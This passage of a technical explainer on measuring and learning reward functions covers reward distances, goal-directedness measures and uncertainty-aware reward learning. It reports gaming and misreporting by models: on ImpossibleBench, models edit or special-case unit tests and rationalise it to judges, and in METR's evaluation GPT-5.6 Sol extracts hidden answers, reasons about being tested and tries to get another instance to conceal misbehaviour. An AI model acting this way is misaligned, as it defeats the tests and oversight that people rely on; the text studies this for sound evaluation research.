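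A good score for one policy also doesn't show that its reward is safe to reuse. The adversarial method trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy scored −5.43, but new policies trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. A poor score can also mislead, because a good reward looks bad when training fails to optimise it. A score from one environment doesn't show how a reward would work in another, as the corridor robot's locked door demonstrated.

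### Comparing the rewards directly

Comparing two rewards doesn't require training a policy, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they favour the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing which policies are better, and two nearly equal rewards, like the earlier values of 0.01 and −0.01, can favour opposite behaviour.

Two better measures are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from Gleave and colleagues, and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023). Both remove differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour, put the rewards on a common scale, and measure the differences that remain.

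For the first step, a simple version of STARC takes any fixed policy and works out V(s), the return it would collect from each state s. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

the average over next states s′ of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

V acts as a potential, so this cancels any potential shaping. The averaging also removes differences in how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of the same action. The second step divides the adjusted rewards by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. The third step measures the ordinary distance between the two rescaled sets of rewards, which lies between 0 and 2.

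The corridor robot from earlier is a small test case. The discount is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for cleaning and 0 for everything else. The learned reward is also 1 for cleaning, but it is 4.5 for pushing the door and −0.5 for each step in the kitchen. If the fixed policy is "always clean", the corridor is worth 10 under both rewards, while the kitchen is worth 0 under the true reward and −5 under the learned one.

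| Situation | Adjusted true reward | Adjusted learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens, robot cleans | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Door opens, robot pushes it | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 4.5 − 4.5 − 10 = −10 |
| Robot stays in the kitchen | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | −0.5 − 4.5 + 5 = 0 |
| Door locked, robot cleans | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Door locked, robot pushes it | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 | 4.5 + 9 − 10 = 3.5 |

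The adjusted rewards are identical in the building where the door opens, so the distance is 0. In the building with the locked door, the second step turns −1 and 3.5 into −1 and 1, so the distance is 2, the largest possible. STARC therefore has to use the dynamics of the building where the policy will run. Samples of what happens after each action are enough for this, without a written model of the dynamics.

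EPIC ignores the dynamics. Its first step calculates

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which takes care of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1.

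For the corridor rewards, ρ is −0.14 and the EPIC distance is 0.75 when every combination of state, action and next state is equally likely. The distance is large even for the building where the door opens, because the calculation includes pushes that leave the robot in the corridor. Including those pushes is useful as a warning about locked doors, but the calculation also includes trips out of the kitchen, which never happen in either building. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

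The choice of transitions can also hide an error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true PointMaze reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. When they sampled transitions from a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.017, while the reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.069. But policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. When they sampled from a mix of random and expert behaviour, which reached the far side of the wall more often, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

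### What a distance can guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≤ U × (J(best) − J(worst)) × distance,

where J is the true return and U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. They also prove a lower limit, that some such pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

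EPIC also gives an upper limit on the loss, but that limit scales with the size of the numbers in the reward instead of the range of possible returns. Those numbers can be large even when all policies have almost the same return, so a loss that is small relative to them may still be most of the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no lower limit on the loss, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that always rank policies identically.

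If the distance between the two rewards is small enough, the inequality guarantees that the policy maximising the learned reward has a positive policy bias. At larger distances, the inequality does not determine the sign of the bias. The distance measures the largest disagreement between the two rewards, while the sign depends on the particular policy.

The vase robot shows the difference. If we treat each cleaning run as a single decision, the first step just subtracts the average reward, and the dirt-only reward is at an EPIC distance of 0.59 from the true reward, or 1.19 by STARC. Those figures are the same whether training stops at careful cleaning (a policy bias of 1) or at reckless cleaning (−0.14). Another learned reward gives 4 for wandering, 10 for careful, 3 for brisk and 7 for reckless cleaning. Its EPIC distance is slightly worse, at 0.62, yet maximising this reward leads to the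 careful policy.

Distances still predict average losses fairly well. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random worlds and correlated each distance with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the simple STARC distance, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. A poor choice of how to scale and measure reduced the correlation of an EPIC-like distance to 0.052.

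Estimates from samples are harder to interpret. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the real distance is 0. This is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the true reward reversed. Seen alone, the 0.90 estimate could easily have led an analyst to reject a reward equivalent to the true one, so an estimate needs to be compared with the estimate for a reward known to be equivalent.

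### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

Both methods so far need the true reward. A conflict test needs only situations where the behavior that serves the intended goal is obvious and differs from the behavior that serves the stand-in, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such situations from programming tasks. A language model receives a written description of what the code should do and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check the code's output. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests so that they contradicted the description. In one version, a single expected output is wrong, and in the other, the tests require two different outputs for the same input. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so any solution that passes the tests violates the instructions.

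The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. Each task appears in both versions. For SWE-bench, the project's original solution and an empty one both had to fail the altered tests. This check removed 8.8 percent of the single-answer changes and 3.4 percent of the contradictory ones.

The strictest prompt told models not to alter the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Models could submit up to 10 times and saw which tests had failed. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed by cheating.

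| Tasks | Condition | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one wrong answer | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory answers | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory answers | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory answers | Strict prompt and a way to call for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one wrong answer | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory answers | Looser prompt | 92% |
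| LiveCodeBench, contradictory answers | Strict prompt | 1% |

Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often it had run, or redefined equality so that two different answers counted as equal. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, o3 cheated in 49 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 percent. The option to call for help lowered o3's rate to 12 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are all 2025 models, so the rates don't describe current ones.

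To turn a cheating rate into a policy bias, somebody has to choose a value for each outcome and a reference. If each task counts as 1 without cheating and 0 with it, and the reference is GPT-5 without the help option, then GPT-5 with the option has a policy bias of 0.83. But GPT-5's cheating rates range from 1 to 92 percent, so it is hard to describe the model as having a single lean. The prompt is part of the situation, and a small change in its wording can matter more than the choice of model.

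The rate also applies only to tasks where there is a conflict. If 2 percent of ordinary tasks had a faulty test, a model that cheated on 54 percent of those would cheat on about 1 percent of all its tasks. An attempt to cheat counts only if the code passes, so a model with a low rate may still have tried to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because a model must understand a project before it can cheat its tests.

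### One model, three scores

Cheating can also distort a test that was not about cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced in June as the company's new flagship, by estimating its *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

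METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
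| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The last row resembles a learned return, because it gives credit for whatever the scoring program accepts. The first row is closer to a true return. Neither measures the model's ability, since a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have finished the task honestly. Leaving those runs out didn't solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

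The intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule. An interval of 5 to 40 hours could be much wider under a different rule.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Another way to measure a lean is to ask which goals would have predicted the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts with a candidate goal, written as a reward. For every return the agent could achieve, it finds the most random policy with that return. These policies follow the soft-optimal model described earlier, with a number β for how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. A β of 0 means acting at random, and a negative β means avoiding the goal. Then

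MEG = highest average, over all values of β, of [log π_β(chosen action) − log(1/number of available actions)].

The score is 0 if the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and finding the cheese is worth 1 while missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same. That policy gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

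A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the score, which is negative whenever the policy does worse than random. This version has the same sign as policy bias with a random reference.

Of the vase robot's four choices, reckless cleaning removes the most dirt and earns the least true reward, with no ties. The robot's MEG is therefore log 4 (about 1.39) for both dirt and true reward, the highest possible score with four choices. The signed version gives −1.39 for true reward, but it can't show whether the robot is trying to remove dirt or break vases.

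MEG also measures the evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal, not how well it achieves that goal. MacDermott and colleagues trained optimal policies in a grid world and made the goal region larger. The MEG score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies would have reached the goal anyway. Policy bias would have been 1 in every case.

When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of possible rewards and reports the highest score, which depends heavily on the set chosen. If the rewards can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some reward in the set simply favours what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the set leaves out what the policy pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. The calculation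 also requires running other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure. It tests whether models use the capabilities they have when a larger task requires combining them. A robot that can steer round vases when asked, but doesn't while cleaning, would score poorly. The study covered models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The score reflects only how fully a model uses its capabilities on a given task, so a low score is not evidence that the model was pursuing something else.

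False beliefs make it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. A robot that drives into a vase because its map shows an empty corner may have the right goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's behaviour against both the facts and the agent's own representation of its surroundings. It also cites an objection by Rajcic and Søgaard that scoring behaviour against possible goals works poorly when the goals are vague or underspecified, or when several agents interact. All three conditions are common in the work people give to language models.

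### Separating a lean from incompetence and noise

One broken vase may be bad luck, and a dirty floor may mean that the robot can't clean. Repeated runs address the problem of luck, but many may be needed. Suppose the reckless robot breaks no vases on half of its runs and two on the rest, while the wandering robot breaks one on a tenth of its runs. Their average true returns are 0 and 1, but individual runs vary by much more than this difference. After 25 runs of each policy, a 95 percent interval around the difference is about ±4.1, which is too wide to determine the sign of the bias. Narrowing it to ±1 takes about 420 runs of each. Testing both robots in the same offices would usually take fewer runs, because some of the variation then affects both robots and cancels out.

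Running one trained policy repeatedly shows only how that policy leans. Measuring how a training method leans requires repeating the training as well, as Gleave and colleagues did nine times for each reward.

The same arithmetic helps show which differences on ImpossibleBench are reliable. If each task counts once, GPT-5's 54 percent on 349 tasks has a 95 percent interval of about ±5 points. Its 4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is within the margin of error, unless a task-by-task comparison shows otherwise. The 2.9 percent is 3 tasks out of 103, with an interval from about 1 to 8 percent. The fall from 54 to 9 percent is far too large to be chance.

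To rule out incompetence, a test needs a matched control, which is the same task without the conflict. Here the original programming tasks are the control. A model that solves the originals but cheats on the altered versions has the skill and is using it to pursue the stand-in. If a model fails both, the results are not evidence about its goals.

Controls also show whether a remedy reduces honest performance. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance but prevented only cheating by editing the tests. Allowing several submissions instead of one would have looked like an improvement on the SWE-bench originals alone, where the average pass rate rose from 80 to 83 percent, but cheating on the contradictory versions also rose, from 33 to 38 percent.

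### Tests that the model recognises

None of these precautions helps if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model would cheat on half of all conflicts in real work but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well on those. Its cheating rate in testing would be 10 percent, and more runs would only narrow the interval around that wrong number. Testing could also overstate cheating, if a model treats an obvious test as a puzzle where only passing counts.

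METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Still, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies.

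METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It credits OpenAI with monitoring the model's use inside the company and with not training the model against its written reasoning, which would encourage it to hide its intentions. METR argues that a test before release can't settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In this case, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

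### Judging by another learned reward

When researchers can't write down the true reward or build a clear conflict, they often use another model to judge the policy. The judge's standard is also a learned reward, and it may be wrong in the same places as the one being tested. A policy that exploits a shared error will then seem to lean towards the goal.

Because every pass on an impossible task is a known case of cheating, Zhong and colleagues could measure how much cheating a judge misses. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In one case, the task was to replace outdated option names in a database tool, but the altered test required the tool to give the old names priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained it as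 backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

A known detection rate allows a rough correction of the measured cheating rate. If a judge flags 30 percent of runs and never flags an honest one, a detection rate of 65 percent would put the real cheating rate at about 46 percent, and a detection rate of 42 percent would put it at about 71 percent. But this correction works only if the new cheating resembles the cases used to measure the detection rate. Training against the judge would make that less likely, because it would favour whatever cheating the judge misses.

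Agreement among several learned rewards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share the same mistakes. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another when no true reward is available, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This is sensible if the methods make different mistakes, but ten reward models trained on cleaning runs in which no vase broke could agree almost perfectly and all fail to penalize breaking one.

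## Reward learning that allows for what is still unknown

When many penalties for a broken vase fit the data, an ordinary reward model still outputs only one. Some methods avoid this by treating the reward that designers supply as evidence of what they want and keeping every reward that fits the evidence as a candidate. This helps with omissions and partial identifiability. It helps less when a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, the problem minimax-regret training addresses.

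### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that they choose one that works well in those situations and may not have thought about any others. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(b × true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour the proxy produces),

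where a larger b means more skilful designers. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy they chose into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is either 0 or 20, with even odds, and the designers write a reward that counts only dirt. If their training office has no vases, this reward produces the same true return under both penalties, so the odds stay even. If the office has vases, the reward produces reckless cleaning, which returns 10 if the penalty is 0 and −10 if it is 20. The designers could instead have written a reward that produces careful cleaning, which returns 8 under either penalty. The chance that the penalty is 20 then falls to 21 percent if b is 0.1, and to about 0.02 percent if b is 0.5.

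The lack of a vase term in the reward is therefore evidence that the designers were indifferent to vases only if the training environment contained them. To use this evidence, the robot needs an accurate record of that environment. If the office had vases and the designers overlooked them, the robot would wrongly infer that the designers didn't care about vases.

The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, because it requires planning with every proxy the designers might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sampled some of those proxies or used a shortcut, in which they computed how the robot would behave in training under the stated reward and treated that behaviour as expert demonstrations.

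The test environment for the method was Lavaland, a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. In one version, the robot had an input for lava that had never been active in training. In another, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava input, only 50 noisy numbers describing each square.

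The robot entered lava substantially less often when it planned cautiously over the candidate rewards than when it took the stated reward literally, even when it saw only the raw numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as a target. These results from 2017 are a proof of concept with simulated designers, small maps and linear rewards.

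Later versions loosened some of the restrictions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about designers but otherwise requires only that approximate Bayesian inference over the candidate rewards is feasible. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole path.

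### The average or the worst case

Once the robot has a list of candidates, it still has to choose a policy. The table shows the return of each of the four cleaning policies when the penalty is 0 and when it is 20.

| Policy | Penalty 0 | Penalty 20 | Average, odds 50:50 | Average, odds 95:5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Careful | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
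| Brisk | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.8 | 5 |
| Reckless | 10 | −10 | 0 | 9 | −10 |

With even odds, careful cleaning has both the best average and the best worst case. If the penalty of 20 has only a 5 percent chance, reckless cleaning has the best average, but careful cleaning still has the best worst case. Careful cleaning has the best average when that chance is above 25 percent, brisk cleaning when it is between 6.25 and 25 percent, and reckless cleaning when it is below 6.25 percent.

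Maximising the average is the same as planning with a single average reward, which at odds of 95:5 has a penalty of 1 per vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected it for their experiments because it ignores the uncertainty they had worked to calculate. It is still reasonable if the probabilities are reliable and the designers can tolerate the loss. But using many robots doesn't spread the risk. If the penalty is 20, it is 20 in every office, so a thousand reckless robots would all do harm at once.

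Guarding against the worst case also has drawbacks. If the penalty turns out to be 0, careful cleaning has a policy bias of 0.75, so the robot gives up a quarter of the possible gain. The approach also ignores how unlikely a candidate reward is. If the list includes a reward under which the dirt is part of an art installation and removing a unit lowers the reward by 1, the careful policy could return −8, and the best worst-case choice would be to stay switched off. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

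Comparing policies by their worst case also requires a reference point for the returns. Adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't change which policy is best under that reward, but it can change which policy has the best worst case. If the returns in the table are measured relative to reckless cleaning, the careful policy scores −2 under the first penalty and +18 under the second, while the reckless policy scores 0 under both. The reckless policy then has the better worst case, so a cautious rule that goes by the worst case would choose it.

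Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, including the robot's starting state and its average experience in training. The training average worked best in Lavaland, which they attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They also found it safer to choose the worst candidate separately at each step than to choose one for the whole path, which works only if one of the sampled candidates is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

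### Between the two extremes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the average and the worst case with one formula. They imagine an opponent who can make low rewards more probable but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from the original probabilities. The resulting pessimistic reward is

−β × log(average of exp(−reward / β)).

When β is very large, the opponent changes nothing and the formula gives the average. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the worst case. Here are its values for the cleaning policies at odds of 95:5.

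| β | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 8 | 8.80 | 9 | Reckless |
| 10 | 8 | 8.76 | 7.23 | Brisk |
| 1 | 8 | 7.70 | −7.00 | Careful |
| Near 0 | 8 | 5 | −10 | Careful |

A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the reward's variance from its average. Hahami and colleagues show that this matches their formula exactly if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and the multiple is 1/(2β). The vase penalty is far from normally distributed, since it is probably 0 but might be 20. With β at 1, the shortcut rates brisk cleaning at 8.42 and prefers it to careful cleaning, because variance understates a rare but large loss. With β below 0.5, it rates reckless cleaning below −10, which is lower than the value under either candidate reward.

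Their paper contains no experiments, and a formula can't determine how much caution a task deserves. They suggest setting β to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, but acknowledge that the two have different purposes.

### Asking people

A robot that is unsure of the penalty can also ask what it is. If penalties of 0 and 20 are equally likely, its best option without more information is to clean carefully, for a return of 8. If it could learn the penalty first, it would clean recklessly when the penalty was 0 and carefully when it was 20, for an average return of 9. Knowing the penalty therefore raises the average return by one unit of dirt per run.

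One well-chosen question can provide most of the benefit of knowing the penalty. Suppose the robot asks someone to compare a careful run with a reckless run that broke a vase. Under the usual model of noisy choice, a person whose penalty for a broken vase is 0 prefers the reckless run 88 percent of the time, and a person whose penalty is 20 almost never does. Acting on the answer raises the expected return from 8 to 8.88. Comparing two runs in which nothing broke would not raise it, however often the robot asked. People's time is valuable, but the answer stays useful on later runs, so even a question that takes a long time to answer can be worthwhile if the robot will clean for years.

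The question is worth asking because the robot is uncertain. If it had settled on the average penalty, it would gain nothing from the answer. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues more generally that uncertainty about the goal gives a system an incentive to seek supervision. But the robot must not gain from steering the answer, or it could use the question to rig what it learns.

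### Changing the proxy as circumstances change

Designers can also keep revising the reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis models this as a series of rounds. In each round, the designers inspect the state of the world, then give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off. Each proxy only needs to be accurate near the current state, so the robot must not change the world much before the next inspection.

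Hadfield-Menell proves that, under the same conditions as in the earlier model of omitted attributes, the robot reaches the best state if in each round the proxy counts the attribute that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would benefit least, and the robot holds all the others constant.

For example, suppose people care about the sum of three attributes, currently at 4, 3 and 2. An attribute at level x costs 2^x, and the total budget is 28, which the current state uses up. In the first round, the robot trades the first attribute against the third until both are at 3.32, which raises the total from 9 to 9.64. In the second, it trades the second attribute against one of those two until both are at 3.17, which raises the total to 9.66. The best possible total is 9.67, so two rounds give a policy bias of 0.99.

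This addresses the problem of attributes omitted from the proxy, but Neth's objection still applies because someone has to measure those attributes. Hadfield-Menell combines repeated revision of the proxy with inverse reward design, so that each new proxy adds to the evidence from earlier ones instead of replacing it. The thesis reports that, in studies with human participants, this approach reduced the effort of designing rewards and improved the robot's performance in new environments.

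### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell's basic version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot learns from what the person does, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but the person knows that the robot is learning and can act in ways that teach it. For example, a person cleaning alone might never go near a vase, but to teach a robot they might walk up to it and steer conspicuously around it, even though this takes longer.

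This helps when the reward is only partly identifiable, because the person can choose behaviour that distinguishes between the remaining candidate rewards. The thesis shows that teaching this way can be substantially more efficient than imitation-based methods.

The gain depends on the person and the robot understanding each other. In one of the thesis's models, the person has to learn which of several options is best while the robot assists. If the person uses actions purely as signals and the robot interprets them correctly, the pair can learn as well as possible, but if the robot assumes a different code, it can do arbitrarily badly. An assistance game therefore makes the behavioural model more important, since the robot could mistake a detour meant to teach it something for a preference for long walks.

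### Repairing a proxy with preferences

Starting from nothing and asking people about everything is wasteful when a handwritten reward is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, which keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction to add to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
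2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask people to compare pairs of runs, one from each policy.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

The fitting step minimises the usual prediction error plus two penalties. The first discourages changing the rewards of pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. The second discourages changing the reward of the run that people preferred in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. The correction therefore tends to lower the worse run's reward instead of raising the better one's. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

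The vase robot shows why the second penalty matters. Trained on dirt alone, the robot cleans recklessly, and people who compare this with the reference policy, which wanders, mostly prefer wandering. Raising the reward for wandering from 2 to above 10 would fit their answers, but the robot would then wander. Subtracting at least 8.9 for each broken vase would also fit them, and careful cleaning would then score highest. When the researchers removed the two penalties, their method did give too much reward to the reference policy's poor actions.

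The correction might instead apply only to the reckless style of cleaning. The robot would then switch to brisk cleaning, which is better than wandering, but comparisons with the reference would never show that careful cleaning is better still. The full algorithm therefore keeps a set of policies that could still be the best. When the usual comparison would provide too little information, it falls back on comparing the two policies in the set that differ most in the features it is uncertain about.

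With the fallback, total regret over T rounds provably grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds would roughly halve the upper bound on average regret. The proof assumes that a run's return is a linear function of known features and that people's choices follow the standard noisy model.

They left the fallback out of their experiments, where it would have been intractable, so the bound doesn't cover the version they tested. A second theorem covers versions without the fallback. Once the trained policy stops changing, its true return is at least that of the reference, so its policy bias is not negative. But this theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on regret, while the simulated preferences in the experiments were noisy and based on return.

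The tests used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments described earlier. The researchers scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1, which makes each score a policy bias. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, including when the reference was a randomly initialised policy.

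Two of the alternatives used uncertainty to choose their questions, asking about the pairs of runs on which their reward models disagreed most. They needed more answers, which suggests that disagreement alone can be a poor guide to which questions matter. Comparing the trained policy with a reference focuses directly on the behaviour that optimisation has produced.

The results are averages over only three training runs. The preferences came from the true reward, because collecting enough answers from human experts would have cost too much. In the glucose environment, training on the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had eventually made the policy worse, so the repair didn't make the reward safe at every level of optimisation pressure.

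### Uncertain rewards for language models

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers train several models and measure how much their scores differ, or train one model to predict a range of scores. Hahami and colleagues warn that a small group of models gives a poor estimate. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent.

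*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in learned rewards, using models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently the best, and the choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method. Gains diminished as the models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The study deliberately didn't train any policies on the rewards, so it doesn't show which method reduces reward hacking.

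Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested caution in best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses to maths problems from GSM8K. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 responses.

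| Problems | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Caution helped in all three cases, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K. But in two of them the best choice was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response, so part of the benefit came from relying less on a bad reward model. On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3 percent with fewer responses to choose from. A designer who knew how many responses to sample could have had most of the improvement without the extra network, although finding that number requires correct answers to check against.

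Uncertainty can also enter during training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, consider a common training method that scores a group of responses and reinforces those above the group's average. In their illustration, a wordy response gets an unreliable score of 20 and a genuinely good one gets 8. The average is 9, so training encourages the first and discourages the second. Their remedy multiplies each response's deviation from the average by

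variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of this score's error).

An unreliable score then has little effect. But the formula still subtracts the unweighted average of 9, so the good response would count as slightly below average. According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments only test whether it can identify reliable scores. It did this better than the alternatives on three datasets. In the more reliable half of one dataset, it explained 79.4 percent of the variation, against 77.0 percent for the next best method.

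Other positive results are also hard to extend to deployed large language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but in grid worlds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports less over-optimisation in language models. Its reward model breaks each reward into a few non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress features such as length and style that people wrongly favour in their ratings.

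### When the uncertainty is wrong

All of these methods can be confidently wrong if the true reward is not among the candidates. If the vase robot considers only penalties from 0 to 4 and compares worst cases, it will prefer brisk cleaning, which returns at least 8.2, to careful cleaning, which returns 8. If the real penalty is 20, brisk cleaning returns only 5. Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves a related result for a robot that learns from a person's orders. If the robot's model of the person's preferences omits something the person cares about, there is always some chance that it will act badly, however long it learns.

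Feedback can also repeat the original error. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, argues that keeping a full distribution over rewards helps with spurious correlations. For example, if people liked a few emojis, the system should remain unsure whether they would like many. But keeping a full distribution doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased.

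If the people comparing the careful and reckless runs can't see the broken vase, they will usually prefer the reckless run because it removed more dirt. Under the standard model, someone who assigns a broken vase a penalty of 20 would make that choice about once in 66 million comparisons. A single such answer therefore makes the robot almost certain that the penalty is 0. If the robot ignores penalties this improbable when it plans for the worst case, its planning no longer protects the vases.

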